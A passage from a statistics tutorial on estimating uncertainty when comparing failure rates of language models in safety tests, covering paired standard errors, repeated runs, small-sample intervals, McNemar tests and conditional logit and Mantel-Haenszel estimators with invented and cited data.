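For new prompts, the standard error is the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by √n. In the invented data, the standard deviation would be about 27.3 points, so the standard error would be 27.3/√300, or about 1.58 points. The spread of the differences already includes both B and W/K, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate them separately, and the method works even with one run per prompt. It assumes that the prompts are independent draws, so groups of related prompts need clustered standard errors. Small test sets need other methods.

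The tested-prompts interval requires at least two runs per prompt in each arm. If f is a prompt's failure share in one arm, f(1 − f)/(K − 1) estimates the variance of that share. For the prompt that failed three of five runs in one arm and one of five in the other, the estimates are 0.06 and 0.04. Summing these estimates over all prompts and both arms, dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard error. Dividing by K instead of K − 1 would make the interval about 11% too narrow at five runs.

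Subtracting the average within-prompt part from the variance of the paired differences gives an estimate of B. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that skipping this correction produced errors of about 70% on a mathematics test with five runs per question, even with 2,000 resampled questions. In the invented data, the uncorrected estimate would be 13 times too large. The corrected estimate can be negative, which usually means B is too small to measure with the available runs.

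Many evaluators prefer the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws n prompts from the test set with replacement and recomputes the result. Latif and colleagues did this 5,000 times, keeping all of a prompt's runs from both models together to preserve the pairing. The resulting interval applies to new prompts, but it doesn't cover errors by the judge or variation between training runs. Latif and colleagues trained only one model with each method.

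Zhou and colleagues also resampled the runs within each chosen prompt. This counts some of the run noise twice, since the observed failure shares already contain it. In simulation, it widened the intervals for their single scores by at most 4.8%. The increase can be much larger for a paired difference, because run noise makes up more of its variance. In the invented data, resampling the runs as well would raise the standard error from 1.58 to about 2.08 points, so resampling only the prompts is better for paired differences.

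Another common shortcut is to repeat the whole test five times and use the standard deviation of the five overall scores as the measure of noise. This leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and it estimates the run noise poorly because it uses only five numbers. In an example from Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimated this way was about 500 times as variable as the variance computed from each question's results.

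### Do repeated runs help much?

Repeating questions can reduce only W/K. Miller therefore advises repeating each question until the run noise is small compared with the variance between questions, after which more runs help little. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time falls from about 13 points with one run per question to about 7.5 with ten. In the invented data, it falls from 9.6 points with one run to 4.4 with five.

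Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run noise, because this can increase the variance between questions. Suppose the probabilities of a correct answer on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeating each question more times cannot reduce that variance. In a safety test, a lower temperature would also change the failure probabilities that the evaluator wants to measure.

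The two largest sets of measurements seem to conflict on how much repeated runs help. Wang's paper, first released in December 2025 and since revised, compares every pair of models on many public benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. Its "prediction noise" corresponds to W and its "data noise" to B. Prediction noise was usually larger for paired differences. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, it was about a sixth.

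Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show the combined effect of pairing and repetition for typical pairs of models with accuracy near 50%. "Averaging" means running each problem enough times to remove most of the run noise.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
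| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging over runs and pairing each reduce the standard error by about a third on their own. Using both reduces it by a factor of three to six, because averaging removes the run noise and pairing removes most of the remaining noise.

Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit from repeating runs. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the typical model in their main analysis, and by at most 23% for any model. On average, 79.7% of the problems either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little run noise to remove.

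The findings disagree mainly because Wang's is about paired differences and Zhou and colleagues' is about single scores. Repeating runs can reduce the variance of a single score by a factor of at most 1 + W0/V0, where W0 is the within-prompt variance in that arm. For a paired difference, the limit is 1 + W/B. When the same prompts tend to fail in both arms, pairing makes B much smaller than V0, while the run noise from the two arms adds up, so repetition helps a paired difference more than a single score. In the invented data, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the baseline rate by 51% and the interval for the average effect by 87%, compared with one run per prompt.

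Temperature also affects the noise. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3, where models repeat themselves more than at higher temperatures. On a code-reasoning benchmark, Wang found that prediction noise made up most of the total at temperature 0.8 and data noise made up most of it at 0.2, although the total was similar at both temperatures.

It isn't clear which pattern is more typical of safety tests. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness. In Larsen's safety data, most prompts had a refusal probability close to 0 or 1, which leaves little run noise in a single arm. An intervention that moved some of those prompts from always failing to never failing would also make B large, so repetition would help little even with pairing.

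Latif and colleagues had a practical reason to repeat their evaluations. They compared the original model with a version trained by another method, GRPO, in two evaluations at temperature 0. The recorded settings matched, but the differences were +3.0 and −5.5 points, either of which could easily have been mistaken for a real effect. With eight sampled runs per prompt, the difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +1.6.

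### Dividing a budget between prompts and runs

Suppose first that the budget limits only the total number of runs, T, and not the number of prompts. Since T = 2nK, the variance for new prompts is 2(KB + W)/T, which grows with K. The most precise design therefore uses one run per prompt in each arm. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives the same result for a single rate. There, k runs of one prompt give the same precision as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) runs on separate prompts, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt.

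For a paired difference, ρ is B/(B + W), which can be very small. In the invented data it is 0.016, so five runs per arm on one prompt give as much information about the average effect as 4.7 runs per arm on separate prompts. For the baseline rate alone, they give only as much as 2.6. Spreading the same 3,000 runs over 1,500 prompts would lower the standard error of the average effect from 1.58 to 1.53 points, which hardly justifies writing 1,200 more prompts.

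Prompts usually do cost something, since someone has to write them and check that they are really harmful or harmless. Let a new prompt cost c and a single run, including its scoring, cost g. Each prompt then costs c + 2Kg in total. Minimizing (B + W/K)(c + 2Kg) gives the best number of runs per arm:

K = √(W/(2B) × c/g).

For the original invented intervention, the best number of runs per prompt, K, is 5.5 × √(c/g), where c is the cost of a prompt and g is the cost of a run. If a prompt costs as much as ten runs, the best K is 17 or 18. For the filter, whose effects vary much more from prompt to prompt, the best K is 1.2 × √(c/g), or about four runs at the same cost ratio. Zhou and colleagues derive a similar formula for a single score. On their benchmark, five runs would be best only if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

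The interval's width changes little near these optima, so a rough guess at the costs is good enough. In their case, using five runs would widen the interval by 9% if problems were ten times cheaper than assumed, and by 1.3% if they were ten times more expensive. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the variances, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems. The pilot is just as useful for a paired comparison, but its estimates of B and W may well lead to the opposite decision.

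The baseline and intervention arms don't need the same number of runs. For a fixed total, the interval for the average effect is narrowest when the ratio of baseline to intervention runs equals the square root of the ratio of their within-prompt variances. In the invented data, this is 1.1 baseline runs per intervention run, so an equal split gives an interval almost as narrow. If an intervention prevents nearly all failures, its results vary little between runs, and extra baseline runs narrow the interval more than extra intervention runs do.

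For the tested-prompts target, the evaluator cannot add new prompts but can choose which ones to repeat. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then use the disagreements between repeated runs to bound how far the score could be from its value over all five planned runs per task. This gave a narrower interval than choosing 1,100 of the planned runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

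The interval lost this advantage when agents could make up to two attempts at a task, and was narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions. The method gives an interval for a single score. To compare two arms, an evaluator could compute a 97.5% interval for each and subtract each end of one from the opposite end of the other, which gives a valid but wide 95% interval for the difference.

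## What if there are few prompts or hardly any failures?

The intervals so far extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. This assumes that the estimate would follow a bell-shaped normal distribution if the test were repeated, and that the data give a good estimate of the standard error. Both assumptions are reasonable for the invented data set, which has 300 prompts and moderate failure rates. But a well-trained model may fail on only a handful of prompts. If it never fails, every score is zero, so the estimated standard error is also zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%.

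The normal formula works little better with one failure than with none. In the chemistry test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 without the agent software gave a harmful answer to one of 50 requests (2%). The formula gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low, since a true rate of 8% would produce at most one harmful answer in about 8% of such tests.

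The bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling a data set with no failures only produces more data sets with no failures.

### How badly do normal intervals perform?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from the range 0 to 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), with one answer per question. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Under the same design, average coverage would be about 77% at ten questions and 50% at three.

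Much of the shortfall comes from tests in which the model gets everything right or everything wrong. When all true rates are equally likely, all possible scores are equally likely too. On a test of 100 questions, two of the 101 possible scores, 0 and 100, give an interval of zero width. These intervals always miss the true rate, and they account for 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses. With three questions, half of all tests give a zero-width interval.

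Uncertainty can be harder to estimate in safety tests than in this simulation because their failure rates cluster near zero. If the true failure rate is 1% and each prompt gets one run, the 95% normal interval contains that rate only 63% of the time with 100 prompts (1 failure on average), 80% with 300 (3 failures) and 93% with 1,000 (10 failures). Coverage therefore depends more on the number of failures than on the number of prompts.

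For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, but it calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. A candidate rate of 5% has a positive standard error even if the test produced no failures, so the interval can't shrink to a single point. For the chemistry baseline, it runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time, compared with 63% for the normal interval.

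The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. It starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, f failures in n single runs give a Beta(1 + f, 1 + n − f) distribution for the failure rate, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

The main simulation favours this method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. A mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide in some small tests, but their coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal intervals.

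Miller, by contrast, relies on the normal approximation for any test with "a large number of questions" and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Miller doesn't defend normal intervals for tests with ten questions, but does apply them to a fictional result on 164 programming problems. Bowyer and colleagues accept them for tests with thousands of questions, so the dispute is over tests with roughly a hundred to a few hundred. The main simulations by Bowyer and colleagues stop at 100 questions, and they decline to name a size at which the approximation becomes safe.

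In that range, the choice of interval often makes little difference unless failures are rare. One of Miller's fictional models solves 83.6% of the 164 problems. The normal interval for its failure rate runs from 10.7% to 22.1%, and the Wilson interval from 11.5% to 22.8%. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, evaluators might as well use it at every sample size for a single rate with one run per prompt.

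### What do zero failures show?

Suppose a model never fails in five runs on each of 300 prompts. The highest average failure rate consistent with this result depends on whether the claim covers the tested prompts or new ones.

Let m be the tested prompts' average failure rate. If every prompt had this rate, the chance of no failures in 1,500 independent runs, five per prompt, would be (1 − m)^1,500. If the rates differ, the chance is lower. This is because the chance is the product of the prompts' success probabilities, each raised to the fifth power, and a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. At m = 0.2%, for example, the chance is 5% if all prompts share that rate. If a single prompt accounts for the whole average, it must fail 60% of the time, and its chance of passing all five runs is 1%.

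Setting (1 − m)^1,500 = 0.05 therefore gives a 95% upper limit that holds for any mix of baselines:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,500) = 0.20%.

For new prompts, let m be the average failure rate in the population. A randomly drawn prompt can pass all five runs only if it passes the first one, which has probability 1 − m. The chance that all 300 prompts pass every run is therefore at most (1 − m)^300, and setting this to 0.05 gives

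m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

Lowering this limit requires an assumption about the baselines. If 0.99% of the population's prompts always fail and the rest never do, a test of 300 prompts has a 5% chance of including none that fail, and repeating the runs doesn't change that. If instead every prompt that can fail does so half the time, the limit is about 0.5%. If all prompts have the same failure rate, it is 0.20%, the same as for the tested prompts. An evaluator who sees 1,500 successes can't tell which of these populations the prompts came from.

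Both limits are close to the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the sample size. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug trials, where the sample size is the number of patients. By analogy, the sample size for new prompts is the number of prompts. For a different confidence level, an evaluator can replace the 3, for example with 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends being flexible about the confidence level in small safety studies.

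The limit for new prompts can also be calculated when a test has a few failures. A prompt's failure rate can't exceed its chance of failing at least once in five runs, so an upper limit on the share of prompts that show any failure is also an upper limit on the average failure rate. If one of the 300 prompts had failed in one or more of its five runs, the exact limit would be 1.6%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures to lower this limit to 0.1%.

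Suppose neither arm has any failures. Every paired difference is zero, so the normal interval for the average effect runs from zero to zero. But each arm could have a small failure rate. Using a 97.5% upper limit for each arm gives a valid 95% interval for the average effect, from −0.25 to +0.25 percentage points for the tested prompts and from −1.2 to +1.2 for new ones. Such a test can rule out a large effect in either direction on the tested prompts, but it can't show that the intervention does nothing.

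### Testing for a difference with few failures

Another invented test has 30 prompts and one run per arm. Three prompts fail in both arms and 20 fail in neither. Six fail only at baseline, and one fails only with the intervention. The failure rate falls from 30.0% to 13.3%, an average effect of −16.7 points.

The exact McNemar test uses only the seven discordant prompts, whose outcomes differ between the arms. For a randomly drawn prompt, the chance of failing only at baseline is the population mean of p0(1 − p1), and the chance of failing only with the intervention is the mean of p1(1 − p0). These chances differ by the mean of p0 − p1, so if the average effect is zero, a discordant prompt is equally likely to have failed in either arm, however much baseline failure rates vary across prompts.

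The seven discordant prompts then behave like seven fair coin tosses. The probability of a split of at least 6 to 1 in the intervention's favour is (7 + 1)/2^7, or 0.0625. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits the other way gives p = 0.125. An intervention with no average effect would produce a split at least this uneven in one test out of eight, so the apparent halving of the failure rate is weak evidence of an effect.

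The exact test produces fewer false positives than its nominal error rate allows, because a few coin tosses have only a few possible outcomes. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test would wrongly detect an effect in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% error rate, the exact test did so 2.0% of the time on average and never more than 3.7% of the time. This also makes it more likely to miss real effects.

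They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its error rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, although unlike the exact test, it doesn't guarantee that limit. For the invented test, it gives p = 0.070. The ordinary McNemar test, which uses a normal approximation, gives p = 0.059. Its error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios but was never above 5.4%.

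A 6 to 1 split is not significant at the 5% level under any version of the test, but at 7 to 1 significance depends on the version. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a medical study with a 7 to 1 split, in which the exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.039. An evaluator should therefore choose the version before seeing the results. The mid-p version is a sensible default, and the exact test suits claims that need a guaranteed error rate.

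### Intervals for a small paired test

An evaluator needs an interval to see how large the effect might be, because a p-value doesn't show this. These are the 95% intervals for the invented test with 30 prompts.

| Method | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −33.2 to −0.2 |
| Exact conditional | −23.2 to +3.7 |
| Newcombe's score-based interval | −34.1 to +1.3 |
| Tango's score interval | −35.0 to +0.8 |

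The normal interval excludes zero, although none of the three versions of the McNemar test rejects the hypothesis of no effect. The exact conditional interval treats the number of discordant prompts as fixed at seven, so it cannot include a fall of more than 7/30, or 23.3 percentage points, even though a second set of 30 prompts could easily include more than seven discordant ones.

*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) compared ten methods in 9,100 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. On average, the nominal 95% normal interval covered the true difference only 85.4% of the time, and the exact conditional interval covered it 78.2% of the time. Zero-width intervals, which both methods give when no pair is discordant, occurred 9.5% of the time. The score-based interval in the table covered the true difference 96.7% of the time on average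 and at least 90.3% of the time in every setting.

Newcombe's method starts with a Wilson interval for each arm. In the invented test, these are 16.7% to 47.9% at baseline and 5.3% to 29.7% with the intervention. The largest plausible fall depends on how far the baseline interval extends above its estimate, 17.9 points, and how far the intervention interval extends below its estimate, 8.0 points. If the arms were independent, the combined distance would be √(17.9² + 8.0²), or 19.6 points.

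Pairing reduces this distance because the same prompts tend to fail in both arms. With r as the correlation between the arms' outcomes, the combined distance is

√(17.9² + 8.0² − 2r × 17.9 × 8.0).

The observed correlation is 0.39, but Newcombe's correction for small samples lowers it to 0.28. The distance is then 17.4 points, so the lower end of the interval is −16.7 − 17.4 = −34.1. The upper end is +1.3, calculated from the opposite distances, 13.3 points down from the baseline rate and 16.3 points up from the intervention rate. Lowering the correlation makes the interval slightly wider, but without this correction coverage fell to 64% in the worst of Newcombe's settings.

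Tango's interval applies the Wilson idea directly to the difference. It contains every value of the difference that a test would not reject, with the standard error calculated as if that value were true. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the formula, and *Paired contrasts* documents ratesci, an R package for paired tests and intervals.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons. Their program draws 10,000 combinations of two success rates and a correlation from a prior that favours positive correlations. It weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed numbers of prompts that pass in both arms, in one or in neither, then calculates the interval from the weighted differences between the two success rates. In their simulations, this method had much better coverage in small tests than the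 non-Bayesian methods they tried. The priors matter most when data are scarce, so an evaluator should report them and check whether a plausible alternative changes the conclusion.

These paired methods require a single yes-or-no outcome per prompt in each arm. With several runs per prompt, an evaluator could record whether each prompt failed at least once, but the result would then depend on the number of runs, K. If both arms have plenty of failures and only the prompts are few, evaluators usually keep the paired differences but replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which is 2.26 for ten prompts. The t interval still has zero width when all the paired differences are equal, so it doesn't help when failures are very rare. A hierarchical Bayesian model can use all the runs in that case, but it requires an assumption about how the baselines are distributed.

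## What do fixed-effects models add?

A fixed-effects model gives each prompt its own constant, so it can use every run without any assumption about how the baselines are distributed. In the simplest, linear model, a run's score is its prompt's constant, plus an effect shared by all prompts if the run is in the intervention arm, plus noise. The constant absorbs everything a prompt's runs have in common, including the baseline.

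Suppose a prompt has K0 baseline runs, K1 intervention runs and a paired difference d. The model's estimate of the effect is a weighted average of these differences:

sum of w × d, divided by the sum of w, where w = K0K1/(K0 + K1).

In a balanced test, the linear model's estimate is exactly the mean paired difference, because every prompt has the same weight (2.5 with five runs per arm). In an unbalanced test, the model gives more weight to prompts with more runs. A prompt with five baseline runs and one intervention run has a weight of 0.83, and a prompt with runs in only one arm has a weight of zero.

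Suppose an earlier project left 15 extra baseline runs for each invented prompt that usually fails, and all other prompts have five runs per arm. The correct average effect is −24.7 percentage points. Pooling the runs gives −39.7, because the prompts that usually fail contribute most of the baseline runs and raise the baseline failure rate to 65%. The linear fixed-effects model gives −25.6, which is closer because it compares runs only within each prompt. The remaining error comes from the model's weights, which are 4 for each prompt with extra runs and 2.5 for each of the others.

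These weights would give the most precise estimate if the intervention had the same effect on every prompt and the runs were equally noisy. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) describes the fixed-effects estimate as a variance-weighted average of the individual effects, and contrasts it with the mean-group estimator, which weights all units equally. Equal weights match the average effect as defined here, so they are the better choice if every prompt has a reasonable number of runs in both arms. They are also no less precise in the example, where the standard error for the tested prompts is 1.43 points with equal weights and 1.45 with the model's.

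The weights above are never negative. Weights can be negative if the model has a second set of constants, such as one for each day of testing, as de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018) show in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*.

Dropping the prompts that ran in only one arm can matter more than the weights. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Laage (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models*, call such units "stayers" and warn that the linear model's estimate can be far from the effect in the whole population if stayers differ from the rest. If a filter timed out on all the longest prompts, the estimate would apply only to the shorter ones.

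The default standard error in regression software assumes equally noisy runs and the same effect on every prompt. For the invented filter that works on only half the prompts, the default with five runs per arm would be about 1.50 points, while the correct standard error for new prompts is 2.23. Clustering the standard errors by prompt corrects the problem. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) makes a similar point about the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference, which uses the same weights. That estimate doesn't require a common effect, but the right variance formula depends on whether the groups are fixed or a sample.

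### Why estimating 300 constants misleads

The linear model assumes a common effect in percentage points. The fixed-effects logit assumes a common odds ratio instead:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × arm,

where a is the prompt's own constant, arm is 0 at baseline and 1 with the intervention, and e^b is the odds ratio. In the invented data, a is −1.39, 0 or 1.39 depending on the group, and b is −1.39 for every prompt. The model is exactly true of these data, but the most obvious way to fit it gives the wrong odds ratio.

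This method is ordinary maximum likelihood, which chooses the 300 constants and b that make the observed scores most probable. With one run per arm, the expected results are as follows.

| Hidden group | Fails in both arms | Only at baseline | Only with the intervention | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom fails | 1.2 | 18.8 | 4.7 | 75.3 |
| Fails half the time | 10.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
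| Usually fails | 40.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| All prompts | 51.2 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 125.3 |

About 176 prompts have the same outcome in both arms. Their constants go to plus or minus infinity, which fits both scores perfectly for any value of b, so these prompts provide no information about the odds ratio.

The other 124 prompts each failed once in two runs. For each of them, the best-fitting constant makes the two fitted failure probabilities add up to 1, the number of failures observed. All 124 prompts get the same constant, so the fitted baseline probability equals the share that failed at baseline, which is 99/124, or 80%. The fitted probability with the intervention is therefore 20%. The odds of failure are then 4 at baseline and 0.25 with the intervention, so the estimated odds ratio is 0.25/4, or 0.0625, instead of 0.25.

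The 80% is the probability that the failure happened at baseline, given that exactly one of the two runs failed. Maximum likelihood wrongly treats it as the probability of failing at baseline.

Breslow and Day (1980), in *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, prove that estimating a constant for every matched pair always squares the correct odds ratio, and so doubles its logarithm. Their textbook uses a study of 63 women with endometrial cancer, each matched here with one woman without it. In 29 pairs only the woman with cancer had taken oestrogens, and in three pairs only the other woman had. The correct estimate is 29/3, or 9.7, but estimating a constant for every pair would give 93.

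Adding prompts doesn't help, because each one adds another constant to estimate from two runs. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameters problem, after a 1948 paper by Neyman and Scott. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) explains that imprecision in the estimated constants carries over into the estimated effect. It also notes that the problem disappears if there are only a few constants, each with plenty of data. An evaluator could use one constant per topic, but prompts on the same topic can still have very different baseline failure rates, so the resulting odds ratio would generally differ from the per-prompt one.

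More runs per prompt reduce the bias. Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, simulated 1,000 units with a true logit coefficient of 1. The average estimate was 2.02 with two observations per unit, 1.38 with five, 1.16 with ten and 1.07 with 20. Breslow and Day report that estimates of an odds ratio of 2 tend to be about 2.5 with two observations on each side of the comparison, and about 4% too high with ten. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that the bias is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations.

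In the invented data with five runs per arm, the model has 301 parameters for 3,000 runs, and its estimated odds ratio tends to about 0.21, when the true value is 0.25. The 95% interval around the estimate would contain the true value only about 60% of the time, and less often with more prompts, because the interval would shrink while the bias remained. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016), which presents bias-corrected versions of these models, also warns that uncorrected intervals can contain the true value far less often than their stated level, even in large samples.

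Oddly, none of this distorts the average effect. Maximum likelihood makes the fitted number of failures in each arm equal the observed number, so the average difference in fitted probabilities over all 300 prompts equals the mean paired difference, −24.7 points in the example. But the predictions for a particular baseline are wrong. An odds ratio of 0.0625 implies that a 50% failure rate should fall to 5.9%, when it actually falls to 20%.

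### Cancelling the constants

The solution is to avoid estimating the constants. The method takes each prompt's total number of failures as given and uses only how those failures are divided between the arms. Davezies and colleagues trace this solution to Rasch (1961) and Andersen (1970), and also cite Chamberlain (1980).

Let o be a prompt's odds of failure at baseline and ψ the common odds ratio, so its odds with the intervention are ψo. With one run per arm, the two ways of failing exactly once have the probabilities

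only at baseline: o/[(1 + o)(1 + ψo)]

only with the intervention: ψo/[(1 + o)(1 + ψo)].

The second divided by the first is ψ, because the terms involving the prompt's baseline cancel. If a prompt fails exactly once, the failure therefore falls in the intervention arm with probability ψ/(1 + ψ), or 20% for an odds ratio of 0.25, whatever the prompt's baseline failure rate. In each hidden group in the table above, failures only at baseline are four times as common as failures only with the intervention, although the groups have very different baselines.

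The estimate is the ratio of the counts of the two kinds of discordant prompts, about 25/99, or 0.25. The evaluator doesn't need to know which group any prompt belongs to.

*Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data*, another chapter by Breslow and Day, gives a method for calculating the odds ratio's confidence interval. It starts with an interval for the share of discordant prompts that failed only with the intervention and converts both ends into odds. Here the share is 25/124, or 20.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 14.0% to 28.1%, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.16 to 0.39. The McNemar test in the previous section uses the same discordant prompts to test whether the odds ratio is 1. Reading 0.25 as the odds ratio for each prompt requires assuming that all prompts share the same odds ratio, which the test doesn't require.

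### Using several runs per prompt

With K runs per arm, suppose a prompt fails s times in total. The probability that x of those failures are in the intervention arm is proportional to

C(K, x) × C(K, s − x) × ψ^x,

where C(K, x) is the number of ways to choose x runs out of K. The prompt's constant has cancelled again. Software tries different values of ψ until the expected number of intervention failures, added up over the prompts, equals the observed number. This is conditional logistic regression, available in R as the function clogit.

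The prompt that failed in three of its five baseline runs and one of its five intervention runs had four failures in total. If the intervention did nothing, we would expect two of them in each arm. With an odds ratio of 0.25, we would expect 1.12 in the intervention arm, close to the one failure observed. For all 300 invented prompts with five runs per arm, the 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.21 to 0.30, much narrower than the interval from one run per arm.

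The Mantel-Haenszel estimator is simpler and needs no iteration. Let f0 and f1 be the number of failures a prompt has in the two arms. The estimated odds ratio is

sum of f1(K0 − f0)/(K0 + K1), divided by the sum of f0(K1 − f1)/(K0 + K1).

The prompt with three failures and one failure contributes 1 × 2/10 = 0.2 to the upper sum and 3 × 4/10 = 1.2 to the lower one. With one run per arm, the formula reduces to the ratio of the two counts of discordant prompts. It also works with few runs per prompt, because in a balanced test the expected contributions are proportional to p1(1 − p0) and p0(1 − p1). If all prompts share the same odds ratio ψ, the first is ψ times the second.

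This holds even if a prompt's runs within one arm are correlated, provided the two arms are independent. Conditional logistic regression with several runs per arm assumes that all runs are independent once the prompt is fixed. Mantel-Haenszel, with an interval from resampling whole prompts, is therefore the safer default for a plain comparison of two arms.

The Mantel-Haenszel method can also estimate the ratio of rates, and *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Binary Outcomes Using Stratification* (2022) uses this estimator for clinical trials. In a balanced test, the estimate equals the ratio of the average rates, which is 0.51 in the invented data.

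### What if the odds ratio varies?

*A Note on the Mantel-Haenszel Estimators* (2016) points out that if the odds ratio differs from prompt to prompt, there is no common effect for the formula to estimate.

In a balanced test, the formula instead gives a weighted average of the per-prompt odds ratios. Each prompt's weight is p0(1 − p1), the probability that it fails in one baseline run and passes in one intervention run. The weight is near zero for prompts that almost never fail and for prompts that almost always fail in both arms. It is largest for a prompt that always fails at baseline and never fails with the intervention.

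This average can be very misleading, as it is for the filter, which has an odds ratio of 0 on the half of the prompts where it stops every failure and 1 on the other half. The average weights are 0.5 for the first half and 0.19 for the second, so the estimate is 0.19/(0.5 + 0.19), or 0.28. This is close to the original intervention's 0.25, but none of the 300 prompts has an odds ratio near it, so it would be false to report that the filter "cuts the odds of failure by 72% on every prompt".

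Mantel and Haenszel didn't want to assume a common odds ratio. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a historical review, they thought of their estimate as a weighted average, with weights that could reflect either precision or importance. The review argues that the estimate is useful only if the odds ratios are roughly stable, because the two sums in its formula are not population averages of anything meaningful.

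This objection is somewhat weaker in a paired safety test. When each prompt runs once per arm, the two sums are proportional to the probabilities of failing in just one of the arms. An estimate of 0.28 means that failing only with the filter is 0.28 times as common as failing only without it, whatever the individual odds ratios are, though it isn't the effect on any particular prompt.

An evaluator can check the assumption that the odds ratio is constant by splitting the prompts into categories and comparing the ratios of discordant prompts. This test is weak when there are few discordant prompts. In the cancer study, Breslow and Day compare the odds ratios for gall-bladder disease in women under 70 and in older women. The discordant pairs split 7 to 1 in the younger group and 6 to 4 in the older group, giving estimates of 7.0 and 1.5, yet the test gives p = 0.44. A non-significant result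 is therefore poor evidence that the odds ratio is constant. The test would also miss the filter's behaviour if the prompts it blocks were spread evenly over the categories.

Repeated runs allow a more direct check, because among prompts with the same total number of failures, the split between arms should follow the formula for K runs. With a common odds ratio of 0.25, about 20% of prompts with four failures in ten runs should have no failures in the intervention arm, 51% should have one and 25% two. Under the filter, about 67% would have none, 8% one and 16% two. The filter data should contain about 44 such prompts, enough to make the difference obvious. One run per arm could not reveal this difference, since both interventions would produce discordant prompts in similar proportions.

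### From an odds ratio to percentage points

Prompts that always fail or never fail contribute nothing to the odds ratio, but they still count in the average effect. With five runs per arm, about 26 of the 300 invented prompts would drop out of the logit analysis, 25 because they never failed and one because it always did. The number could be much larger in real test sets, since most prompts in Larsen's data kept the same label in all 20 runs.

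Adding 700 prompts that never fail in either arm to the invented data shrinks the average effect from −24.7 to −7.4 points. The estimated odds ratio stays at 0.25 with the same interval, so a reader who sees only the odds ratio can't tell the two test sets apart.

Knowing the average baseline rate isn't enough either, because the odds ratio applies to each prompt's own baseline. In the mix of 80%, 10% and 10% from the second section, applying an odds ratio of 0.25 to the average baseline of 29.0% would predict a fall of 19.7 points, but the true fall is 17.3 points.

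Economists have the same difficulty with panel data, where they follow many people over a few years. Davezies and colleagues note that the logit coefficient describes only relative effects, and Pakel and Weidner (2026), in *Bounds on Average Effects in Discrete Choice Panel Data Models*, find that the data typically determine only a range for the average effects. An evaluator who runs every prompt in both arms can avoid this problem by using the paired differences to estimate the average effect on those prompts.

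### When is the model worth using?

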